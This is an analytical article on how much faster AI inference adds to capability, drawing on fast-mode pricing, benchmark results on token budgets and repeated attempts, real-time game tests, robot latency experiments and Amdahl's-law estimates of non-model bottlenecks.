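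Diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together, may need far fewer passes to produce a long answer. They can't speed up an existing model, because they have different weights and generate text differently. A developer would need to compare a diffusion model with an ordinary model of similar ability to show that the extra speed doesn't reduce quality.

### What fast service costs, and who can buy it

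Until recently, getting a faster model usually meant buying a smaller or more specialized one. In February 2026, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark wrote code at more than 1,000 tokens a second. The same month, Anthropic released a faster version of Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the standard price (Willison, 2026). It increased the full model's speed from about 68 tokens a second to 170.

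The surcharge for faster inference has shrunk. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists Sol at twice the standard price given in eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing*, though that standard price is a promotion OpenAI promised only until 21 November 2026. Fast mode also doubles the price of a newer, more capable model, whose standard price is given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model and service | Standard price, input / output | Fast price, input / output | Advertised speed-up |
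|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | $5 / $25 | $30 / $150 | 2.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | up to 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast mode | $10 / $50 | $20 / $100 | not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | $4 / $20 | not published | up to 14 times |

Prices are per million tokens. By the k-squared rule, 2.5 times the speed should cost about 1.6 times as much to provide. The surcharges are higher, but they include profit and reflect what customers will pay, so they are an imperfect test of the rule.

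Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for developers says the service runs the same model with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". Fast mode on Claude Opus 5.5 costs $8 for input and $40 for output. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code, its programming tool, also lists Claude Fable 5.2, at $16 for input and $80 for output. Both models run up to 2.5 times faster than in standard mode.

Faster inference can be very cheap for someone who is waiting. A proof that needs 30,000 output tokens would take standard Sol about nine minutes and cost $0.60. At its full advertised speed, Fast mode would finish in under four minutes for $1.20. The extra 60 cents would save more than five minutes, which is about $6.40 for each hour saved. The time saved could be smaller, because this example assumes 134 tokens a second and OpenAI guarantees only 80 for Sol in Fast mode. Ultrafast would need about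 40 seconds.

Fast mode is a worse deal for agents that read much more than they write. Anthropic says it speeds up output but doesn't shorten the wait for the first token, yet customers pay the higher price for input too. Customers who switch to fast mode mid-session also pay again for the whole conversation so far, at the full input price. With 500,000 tokens of context on Opus 5.5, that costs $4 before the model writes anything.

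Customers can now buy speed and quality together, but how much speed they can get depends on who they are. Most paying customers can get up to 2.5 times the standard speed on some of the best models. Anthropic recommends this faster mode for live debugging and other work where a person is waiting. It suggests standard mode for long autonomous tasks, where it thinks speed matters less, but forecasters who expect speed to transform capability care most about those tasks.

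The fourteenfold gain is available to far fewer people. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* says capacity is limited and that the company will choose customers based on availability and how well their work suits the service. Those customers get 750 tokens a second from Sol, which GPT-6 Astra has replaced as OpenAI's flagship. Astra is more capable, but OpenAI offers it only at slower speeds.

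## What faster inference adds when the task waits

A proof or a spreadsheet doesn't change while a model works on it. On tasks like these, speed can improve the result only if there is a deadline. A model that runs s times faster can then generate s times as many tokens before time runs out, so the value of speed depends on how much the extra tokens improve performance.

On many tests, the score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If every tenfold increase in tokens adds b points, then

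gain from running s times faster = b × log₁₀(s)

OpenAI's Ultrafast service runs up to 14 times faster than the standard one, and log₁₀(14) is about 1.15. The full speedup adds 11.5 points if b is 10 and about one point if b is 1.

### How much extra tokens add

Some of the best measurements of b come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The researchers gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than testers usually allow. When a session grew too long for a model to take in, software replaced the older parts with a summary. The models could also submit up to 999 answers to each task. The last two columns of the table below convert the average gains into rates, assuming a logarithmic rise.

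| Test | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain from 14 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | 13 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | 11 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1 |
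| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

These rates are rough. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. The TerminalBench rate comes from a budget increase of only 37 percent. The budgets also include text that the models read, and a higher serial speed shortens only the time spent writing. A model that writes 14 times faster would therefore get through fewer than 14 times as many tokens by the same deadline.

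The gain also depends on how many tokens the deadline already allows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25 percent. A faster model could substantially help a programmer whose deadline allows a million tokens, but on tasks like those in SWE-Bench Pro, it would add almost nothing if the deadline already allowed 16 million.

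Even when a model's score rises only logarithmically, the length of task it can finish can increase greatly. For its cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimates the longest task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the best models complete at least 80 percent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. At that rate, 14 times the tokens would let a model finish tasks between five and six times as long. The score still rises slowly because the tasks in a test vary so much in length that each larger budget brings only a few more within reach.

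The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. AISI also found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. Faster inference would mostly let those two models finish the same tasks sooner.

Other work does need very large token budgets. A simulated hacking exercise called The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In Epoch's MirrorCode test, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't. So at least one model can benefit from a very long computation, although much of the billion was probably text it read rather than wrote.

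How much extra tokens help also depends on a model's training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much inference to keep up. At that rate, a model with 14 times the tokens could match one trained with 6.6 times as much computation, until its performance levels off. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, which supports the forecasters who expect speed to become more valuable as models improve.

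### Repeated attempts

A faster model can also use the extra time to start again. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the chance of success on each attempt. The formula is the same whether the attempts run in parallel or one after another. A model with a 2 percent chance on each attempt has a 25 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

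The 25 percent figure holds only if every problem is equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that the model always solves 2 problems in a set of 100 and never solves the other 98. Its average success rate is also 2 percent, but after 14 attempts at each problem it will still have solved only 2.

One recent test came close to this all-or-nothing pattern. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra attempt the same 50 computer tasks five times. It fully completed 42 tasks every time, two four times and six never. A single run completed 87.2 percent of the tasks on average, and taking the best of five attempts at each task raised this only to 88.0 percent. If every attempt had had an independent 87.2 percent chance of success, five attempts would have completed practically all the tasks.

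Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. After each answer, McFadyen and colleagues told the models either whether it was correct or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three tests, the feedback made no significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded.

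Even the gains without feedback are larger than they would be in practice, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, it took 12 or 13 answers to get 90 percent of the gain, and someone with an open question has no answer key to pick out the right one.

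Repeated attempts are a weak reason to want higher serial speed, since 14 copies at ordinary speed can make 14 attempts by the same deadline. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by the blogger joelbkr, observes that a single attempt typically levels off as it runs longer, and many shorter attempts can recreate the gain from more tokens. If that were true of every task, an operator with enough chips would not need faster ones.

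Speed has an advantage over copies when one long attempt beats several short ones with the same total number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two and found that splitting the budget across several attempts worked best on medical and exam questions, which the models answered without tools. It worked least well on programming and FrontierMath, where the model's files and earlier results stayed available throughout an attempt. This comparison comes close to testing Kokotajlo's argument about serial thought, and the results give it some support. Within one attempt, an agent can use what it learned from a failed test, but a fresh copy has to learn it again.

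### Where longer thinking adds little

On factual questions, extra reasoning may add almost nothing. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort with almost no change in accuracy. On one test, GPT-5 improved by a few percent from low to medium effort but no further at high effort, even though its reasoning more than doubled. Some models, including GPT-5 mini, made up facts more often when they reasoned for longer. A model that never learned a date usually can't work it out, so a search engine would help more than speed.

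Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. The clearest examples in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) come from tasks that researchers built to test when this happens. The same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned, so the problem may not be common. Users of a faster model can also avoid it by stopping the model after the same number of tokens as before.

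### Agents that use a computer

Aggarwal and colleagues also timed agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. They used 50 tasks from a test called OSWorld and 52 longer ones from its successor, OSWorld2. Extra reasoning had different effects on the score and the time for two of Google's Gemini models.

| Model and test | Effort | Score (%) | Seconds per task | Tokens written |
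|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OSWorld | low | 33.6 | 492 | 1,598 |
| | medium | 57.6 | 268 | 4,125 |
| | high | 59.6 | 337 | 5,167 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld | low | 91.6 | 127 | 1,564 |
| | medium | 91.6 | 250 | 5,365 |
| | high | 87.6 | 348 | 8,789 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld2 | low | 35.3 | 1,387 | 19,840 |
| | medium | 59.9 | 2,052 | 49,532 |
| | high | 60.2 | 3,059 | 72,149 |

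The older model was more successful and faster at medium effort than at low effort. At low effort, it wrote fewer tokens but needed 56 model calls per task, compared with about 33 at medium, because it kept repeating failed actions, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet with key combinations. Faster inference at low effort would mainly have let it repeat its mistakes sooner.

Gemini 3.8 Flash gained nothing from medium effort on OSWorld. It scored lower at high effort, but only by two tasks in 50, which could be chance. On OSWorld2, medium effort added almost 25 points, but high effort added only another 0.2 points before rounding and took 49 percent longer.

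With a limit of 25 minutes per task on OSWorld2, Gemini 3.8 Flash would on average have time only for low effort. If it ran 1.4 times faster, it could use medium effort and score far higher. A user who could wait 35 minutes would get that higher score at the model's current speed, and even a 14-fold speedup would add almost nothing to the score.

Faster inference could close some gaps between models more easily than others. On OSWorld, the open model Kimi K3 at maximum effort matches GPT-6 Astra's 89.6 percent at high effort but takes 4.4 times as long, so speeding Kimi up could eliminate the delay. On OSWorld2, Kimi scores 19.2 percent with about 22,000 tokens per task and 28.5 percent with 124,000 at maximum effort, while Astra at low effort scores 68.2 percent with about 10,000. If Kimi's score kept rising at the same logarithmic rate, using 14 times as many tokens as at maximum effort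 would add about 14 points, and matching Astra would take about 1,600 times as many.

Speeding up the computer can make an agent slower. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the time Astra spent waiting for its actions and screenshots from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the whole task then took 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5. The screenshots often arrived before the application had responded. In one case Astra opened a "Save As" window, got a screenshot without the window in it, and 5.8 seconds later asked for another. Aggarwal and colleagues think models haven't learned to work with such a quick system, since a pause of a tenth of a second would have been enough here. Training could probably fix this.

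### Sixty-eight open problems

Steinhardt expected fast models to be especially useful in fields such as mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can verify. It had one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

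GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so the same money bought about half as many. Astra's lead over Sol therefore came from using tokens better, although two successes are too few to measure the size of the lead.

Astra's prices weren't public during the test, so the software calculated Astra's costs using Sol's prices and let it spend up to $572 on an attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the comparison by recalculating the costs and excluding a third solution, which had cost $405.

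Astra's two solutions took 15 and 16 hours. At 14 times the speed, each could have taken little more than an hour, or somewhat longer including the time to run Lean. But the faster model wouldn't have solved any more problems in this test, because Astra's other attempts ran out of money well before the time limit. If the extra speed had doubled the price, as OpenAI's Fast mode does, both solutions would have cost more than $400 and exceeded the budget.

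Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. These results include the two solutions from the main test.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
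| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none | none |

Spending about eleven times as much raised the number of solved problems from two to five. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. Problem 1 is a conjecture from 1931 that the largest of n whole numbers must grow in proportion to 2ⁿ if no two groups of them have the same sum. Astra disproved it, but only in attempts that cost more than $300.

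The results again look closer to all-or-nothing than to a small chance on every problem. If Astra had an independent 2 percent chance of success in each of the 172 failed attempts, the chance of all of them failing would have been only about 3 percent. The failures don't show that any particular problem is beyond Astra, since it tried each only two to five times. It also wasn't simply repeating itself when it succeeded, since its six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, by Adamczewski and Bloom's first reading.

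Some of the difficulty comes from writing proofs in Lean. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI. Assuming ten tokens a line, standard Sol would need about 62 hours to write the Lean version in one stream, and Ultrafast would need about four and a half. A model that could already do the work might miss a 72-hour deadline because it was too slow.

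Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Astra's failures therefore don't mean that these problems are beyond AI. The new proofs are evidence for the importance of ability if a stronger model found them with a similar amount of computation, and for the value of more tokens if OpenAI searched for much longer.

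### New successes or earlier ones

METR (2026) describes two ways to measure a model whose score improves with more spending. One reports the score once more spending has stopped helping. The other reports the least spending needed to reach a chosen score, which is finite only if the model can reach that score. Faster inference shortens the time needed to reach a score, but it can't raise the level at which the score stops improving. METR has set token limits high enough for the success rates of the models it tests to level off, so a faster copy of the same model should get about the same result on those tests.

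Faster inference brings new successes when a deadline would otherwise stop a model that is still improving. With plenty of money but only 24 hours for each attempt, Astra at its ordinary speed would have missed every solution it found to problems 1 and 571. At 14 times the speed, the longest of those attempts could have taken as little as six hours, and Astra could have solved all five of its solved problems within the limit. Without a deadline, it would have solved the same five at its ordinary speed.

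## What faster inference adds when the task keeps changing

On a real-time task, a faster copy of a model should succeed where a slower copy acts too late. Researchers can test this without a faster model by slowing the task down.

### A hundred games with an adjustable clock

In *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had coding agents build 100 short video games. In the hardest version of one game, the player enters an eight-character code by clicking small keys on an on-screen keyboard that rotates quickly and irregularly. In another, the player must release clutches at the right moment to line up moving gears. For every game, a program with access to the game's internal state proved that a solution existed. A separate agent looked for shortcuts, such as a brake that stopped the moving parts, and sent the game back for repair if it found one.

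The models received screenshots and replied with mouse and keyboard actions, and in the main test they couldn't run code. The software could run each game live, slow its clock, or freeze it until the model acted. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results on the hardest level at its highest reasoning effort. Models often took more than ten seconds to choose an action, so the middle column shows how far the game would advance during a ten-second response.

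| Speed of the game | Game time that passes in 10 seconds | Games passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 10 seconds | 9 |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 seconds | 17 |
| 16 times slower | 0.6 seconds | 48 |
| 64 times slower | 0.16 seconds | 57 |
| Paused | none | 75 |

Astra's weights and speed were the same in every row. The results are good evidence for the forecasters' argument, which implies that a model will start to pass a real-time task once its latency falls far enough. The pass rate rises gradually because some games allow much more time to react than others.

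Aggarwal and Welleck also made a version of each game that didn't require quick reactions. In the keyboard game, for example, the keys stayed still while the player decided. Astra passed 66 percent of these versions, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57 percent, compared with 5 percent of the live games. Both models could therefore do most of the tasks, but not in time.

More reasoning helped only when there was time for it. In the live games, Astra's pass rate was 8 percent at low effort and 9 percent at the highest. The rate rose from 42 to 57 percent between the same effort levels when the games were slowed 64-fold, and from 58 to 75 percent in the paused games. A faster model would therefore gain in two ways on tasks that keep changing, because it would act sooner and have time to reason more.

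### Where a slower game differs from a faster model

If a model takes ten seconds to respond and the game runs 16 times slower, the game advances by about 0.6 seconds, just as a live game would if the model's whole response took that long. Slowing the game therefore has the same effect as shortening the model's entire delay, but a higher serial speed shortens only the time spent writing tokens.

Suppose that writing takes eight of the ten seconds, and that waiting in a queue, reading the screenshot and sending data over the network take the other two. Writing 16 times faster would cut the response to 2.5 seconds. That is equivalent to slowing the games fourfold, and Astra passed 17 percent of them at that speed, compared with 48 percent when they were slowed 16-fold. Even if writing took no time, the response would still take two seconds. The split is hypothetical, but by the same reasoning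 Astra would probably fall short of 48 percent with the 14-fold speedup that OpenAI advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sending an action and getting back a screenshot took about 40 to 47 milliseconds (ms) in Aggarwal and Welleck's timing tests. The software didn't slow this exchange along with the game, so at a 64-fold slowdown the exchange took less than 1 ms of game time. A faster model in a live game would still lose the full 40 ms or more on each exchange.

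Pausing a game gives the model more time, but it also gives it three to six images showing how the scene has just moved, instead of the one it receives in a live game. Those extra images may explain some of the difference between 57 percent at a 64-fold slowdown and 75 percent with pausing. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest another explanation, that some tasks stay hard as long as anything keeps moving. Their results for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and much cheaper model, suggest that the images matter. Pausing raised Luna's pass rate from 20.4 to 31.4 percent on games that required it to follow changes over time but not to act quickly. The 57 percent is therefore a better guide to the value of speed than the 75 percent.

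### What more time didn't fix

Averaged over five levels of difficulty, Luna passed 6.0 percent of the live games and 29.8 percent of the paused ones, where it had as long as it needed. On the hardest level, it passed about 15 percent of the paused games, an average that includes versions with simplified controls. Luna also had trouble working out unfamiliar controls. When Aggarwal and Welleck gave it the rules of games with such controls in advance, its live pass rate on those games rose from 11.3 to 16.2 percent.

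Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, passed only 2 percent of the versions that didn't require quick reactions, so faster inference would barely help it on these games. Astra gained so much from extra time because it already had most of the skills the games required.

One of the two researchers played 20 of the hardest live games, each for the first time, and passed nine, or 45 percent. He averaged 2.2 minutes per game, while Astra took 7.2 minutes and $4.50 of computation per attempt. With only 20 games, his true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 66 percent, and other people might do better or worse. Even the low end is well above Astra's 9 percent, so people still have a large advantage in these games when played in real time.

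We can't learn from these games how much ordinary work needs fast reactions, because the agents that built them designed them to require quick reactions. Aggarwal and Welleck also leave open whether progress on these games would carry over to complete games or physical devices.

### Writing a fast program instead

A model can also make up for being slow by writing a program that acts for it. When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed Astra to run code, its pass rate on the live games rose from 9 to 31 percent. For the rotating keyboard, Astra wrote a script that found each key by matching images and clicked it within 200 ms. For the gears, its script estimated how fast each was turning and released the clutch when it predicted the marker would reach the target. The script needed no response from Astra between clicks.

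Code helped Astra more than a fourfold slowdown did, but less than a 16-fold slowdown did. The gain also depended heavily on the model's ability. At low effort, Astra improved from 8 to 14 percent and Luna from 1 to 5 percent. So a better model can partly make up for slow inference, which weakens the case that large models themselves must run much faster.

Scripts also have limits. In a game about tilting a board to roll a ball, Astra's script tracked the ball and steered it through a series of points, but the attempt failed. A script also needs something it can reliably identify in an image and a situation its author could foresee. An image-matching script can't work out what to say to a customer who changes her mind halfway through a phone call.

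### Deadlines measured in minutes

Office tasks can also change while a model works, though usually more slowly. Meta's *ARE* (2025) introduces Gaia2, a test in which AI agents use a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. The clock keeps running while the agent computes, and new messages can arrive before it finishes. Of the 800 original scenarios, 160 focus on time, and Meta limited each of these to five minutes.

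In one example, the agent has to message the colleagues its user will meet that day and ask who should order the cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent orders one itself. Software compares the timing of the agent's actions with a reference solution and allows a margin on either side, so an agent can fail by acting too early or too late.

If an agent takes ten seconds for each step, running it ten times faster saves nine seconds a step but doesn't shorten the three-minute wait. The agent also has to keep track of the time and notice any reply. Once it is fast enough to order the cab within the allowed margin, more speed doesn't improve the result. A very slow model could still fail, and *ARE* reports that stronger reasoning often made agents less efficient. Faster inference would reduce that tradeoff.

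### Robots and moving targets

Models that control robots are usually much smaller than Astra and respond in tenths of a second, but even that can be too slow. Wen and colleagues added controlled delays to π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, as it controlled a simulated robot arm that had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 metres a second. The model succeeded in 71.5 percent of attempts with no delay and 40.5 percent with a delay of 100 ms.

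Delay did less harm in other tasks. When the robot had to pick up a bowl from a support moving at the same speed, the same delay reduced success from 86.5 to 74.0 percent. With nearly still targets, even a 200 ms delay changed success rates by only a few percentage points. Each figure comes from 200 attempts, and Wen and colleagues extended the time limit to make up for the waiting, so the robot didn't fail simply because it ran out of time.

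Delay causes two separate problems. One is that the robot acts on old information. In these tests, π0.5 planned from one set of camera images, and the robot carried out five movements of 50 ms each before it switched to a new plan. The later movements rely on older images, so on average

age of the images = 100 ms + inference latency

With 100 ms of latency, the camera images the robot acts on are 200 ms old on average, and the plate has moved 2 centimetres since they were recorded. The robot has to put the bowl within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, so a 2-centimetre error leaves little room for other errors. Dropping a package into a moving basket is easier because the opening is about 12 centimetres wide.

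The other problem is that in synchronous execution, the robot finishes its movements, requests more from the model, and holds still until they arrive. With 200 ms of latency, these pauses slowed the arm's approach to the moving basket by 34 percent. They also made it hard to pull open a drawer in a moving cabinet, because the hand has to keep up with the handle.

Asynchronous execution removes the pauses by computing the next movements while the robot carries out the current ones. With 200 ms of latency and the basket moving at 0.1 metres a second, this raised π0.5's success rate on the basket task from 48.5 to 81.5 percent. The information was as old as before, so the gain came from keeping the arm moving. Another model, GR00T N1.7, improved only from 30 to 32 percent. Its success rate was just 52 percent even with no delay and a nearly still basket, so most of its failures had other causes.

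A robot can also start a new computation as soon as the last one finishes and switch to each new plan immediately. With 50 ms of latency, it acts on images that are 50 ms old on average, while a model with no latency that plans only once every five movements acts on images that are 100 ms old. In the plate task, π0.5 did better at most speeds with 50 ms of latency and continuous replanning than with no latency and the ordinary schedule. However, computing a new plan 20 times a second takes much more computing capacity.

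Wen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a real arm and another model, MolmoAct2. The model succeeded in every attempt with still objects. With a small bag moving at 0.02 metres a second, raising the latency from 267 to 467 ms reduced its successful pickups from three in five to none. Five attempts per setting are too few to measure the size of the effect, but success fell as latency rose, as it did in the simulations.

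Removing all latency would still leave many failures. Even with no delay, π0.5 succeeded in only 5 to 46 percent of attempts, depending on the task, when targets moved at 0.2 metres a second. It had learned from demonstrations with still objects, and it moved the hand at nearly the same speed however fast the target went. Training on moving objects would probably help more than reducing latency further.

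### When the network is slower than the model

For a robot, the distance to the computer can matter more than the speed of the chip. Wen and colleagues compared four arrangements for the plate task, with the plate moving at 0.075 metres a second. They simulated the robot's success using measured computing times and estimated network delays. The table shows the best schedule for each arrangement.

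| Where the model runs | Computing | Network | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip on the robot | 73 ms | none | 84.5 |
| Nearby server over Wi-Fi | 33 ms | 5 ms | 95.0 |
| Shared server over 5G | 18 ms | 25 ms | 82.0 |
| Distant data centre | 18 ms | 200 ms | 41.5 |

The distant data centre has one of the two fastest chips but by far the worst result. Instant inference would cut its delay only from 218 to 200 ms. The shared server has almost the same total delay as the nearby one, but it can give each robot only five plans a second, so the robot has to act on older images. Improving the shared server's results would require more throughput rather than shorter computing time.

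### When faster thinking makes a robot slower

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Speedup Paradox*, give a simple model of how long a robot takes when nothing around it moves by itself. The robot repeatedly computes a batch of actions and then carries it out:

task time = number of batches × (inference time + actions per batch × time per action)

If inference takes 100 ms and each batch contains ten actions of 50 ms, one batch takes 100 + 500 = 600 ms. Instant inference would reduce this to 500 ms, saving only a sixth of the time. Amdahl's law applies again here, because the arm's movement doesn't speed up.

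The number of batches can also change, because engineers often speed up robot models with methods that make their actions less accurate, such as storing weights with fewer bits. If such a method halves the inference time in the example, a batch takes 550 ms instead of 600 ms. Before the change, a task of 11 batches took 6.6 seconds. If the less accurate actions cause one failed grasp and the robot needs a twelfth batch, the task still takes 6.6 seconds, and a thirteenth would make it slower than before.

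Wang and colleagues found this effect on a real arm that picked up a cube and put it in a box. The model started from random numbers and refined them into movements over several steps, so fewer steps meant faster but rougher inference. On a fast computer, the task took 20 percent longer with one step than with ten. With the delays of a slower computer, the arm finished 9 percent sooner with five steps than with ten, but took 34 percent longer with one. Each setting had only five trials, so the 9 percent gain could be chance.

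When the object moves, cruder inference can be worth its drawbacks. In another experiment, the arm had to grab a cube from a conveyor belt. Over 30 trials, Wang and colleagues gave two points for a firm grasp and one for touching the cube with a single finger.

| Refinement steps | Score with a fast computer (of 60) | Score with a slow computer (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 |
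| 4 | 48 | 45 |
| 16 | 50 | 26 |

On the slow computer, four steps scored much higher than 16 because the robot reacted before the cube had moved too far. With one step, the movements were too poor to score. The comparison between computers is more relevant to the argument for faster inference. With 16 steps, the same model scored 26 on the slow computer and 50 on the fast one. Wang and colleagues simulated the slow computer by lengthening the delay on the fast one, so the quality of the computed actions was the same.

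The best compromise between refinement and reaction speed depends on the task. Wang and colleagues simulated small control models, running 1,024 trials of each setting. With the delays of their slowest computer, a grasping task succeeded in 98 percent of trials with one refinement step but only 23 percent with five. A walking task succeeded in 3 percent of trials with one step, 51 percent with three and 29 percent with five. Grasping required very quick reactions and almost no refinement, whereas walking required both. On their fastest computer, the grasping model succeeded in at least about 97 percent of trials at every setting, so speed no longer made a difference.

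The losses came from giving up accuracy for speed, which a faster chip makes less necessary, so these results don't show that faster chips make robots worse. They do show that a lower latency on a specification sheet is a poor measure of how well or how quickly a robot will work. Wang and colleagues tested only one kind of real arm, on two kinds of task, and didn't cover very fast activities such as table tennis.

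### Fast minds and small bodies

The time per action can fall too, but a robot's size limits how far. The economist Robin Hanson argues this in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of brain emulations. People react in roughly a tenth of a second, and most of the body parts they control take at least that long to swing back and forth. A brain that reacted much faster would cost more and gain little, because the limbs would move no faster. Shorter limbs swing faster, so Hanson concludes that faster minds suit smaller bodies.

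A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that every part of a body shrinks in proportion to its length L. The strength of a muscle or motor depends on its cross-section, which varies as L², while the mass it moves varies as L³. Acceleration therefore varies as L² ÷ L³ = 1/L. The distance a limb travels varies as L, and the time for a movement from rest is

time = √(2 × distance ÷ acceleration), which varies as √(L × L) = L

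A body a tenth as tall can therefore move its limbs ten times as quickly. By this rule, a mind running a thousand times faster than a person's would suit a body about two millimetres tall. In a human-sized body, a half-second arm movement would seem to that mind to take more than eight minutes.

However, the small body is a tenth of the large one's height and has about a hundredth of its strength, so it could assemble tiny parts very quickly but couldn't carry a box of groceries. Work with objects made for people requires bodies of roughly human size, which have to move at roughly human speeds, though strong motors and light materials can make them somewhat faster.

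A falling glass also takes the same time to land however fast the model runs. From a counter one metre high, it reaches the floor in about 0.45 seconds. If the robot's arm needs 0.4 seconds to get there, the model has 50 ms to notice the glass and choose a movement. Cutting the model's latency from 200 ms to 50 ms would let the robot catch a glass it would otherwise miss, but any further cut would only get the hand there slightly earlier.

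A very fast model could still use its idle time to control many robot bodies. If it needed 5 ms to plan half a second of movement, one copy could in principle direct a hundred arms in turn. A factory would get more work out of each chip, but the individual arms would not move faster.

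## Human review, experiments and other limits outside the model

An agent that does office work has no arms to wait for, but it still waits for programs to run, files to load and people to read what it has written. If we know how much faster the whole job went, Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much of the time goes on such waiting. Cerebras reports that on GDPval, a set of office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times sooner on the Ultrafast service, which is said to generate text up to 14 times faster. If generation really ran 14 times faster and had taken a share p of the original time,

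5.6 = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/14), so p ≈ 0.88

Generating text would then have taken 88 percent of the time and everything else 12 percent, so even infinitely fast generation would speed up the tasks only by a factor of 8.7.

Both figures come from companies that sell the service, and they may use different baselines. OpenAI compares its "up to 14×" with standard service, but Cerebras doesn't say which service its slower run used. If it was Fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times faster than standard, Ultrafast would have generated text only 14 ÷ 2.5 = 5.6 times faster. Generation would then have taken all of the time, and there would be no ceiling. The slower run more likely used standard service, but even then the actual speed-up in generation may have been below 14 times. If it was ten times, the ceiling would rise from 8.7 to about 11.

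The 12 percent also leaves out the time someone spends checking the result. If a colleague takes as long to check a report as the agent originally took to write it, making the agent 5.6 times faster makes the whole job only 1.7 times faster.

### When code arrives faster than people can check it

The best evidence on checking comes from studies that compare software developers before and after they adopted AI tools. None of these studies varied a model's speed, but they show what happens to the later stages of a job when the first stage becomes much faster.

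He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a package of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main program. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025.

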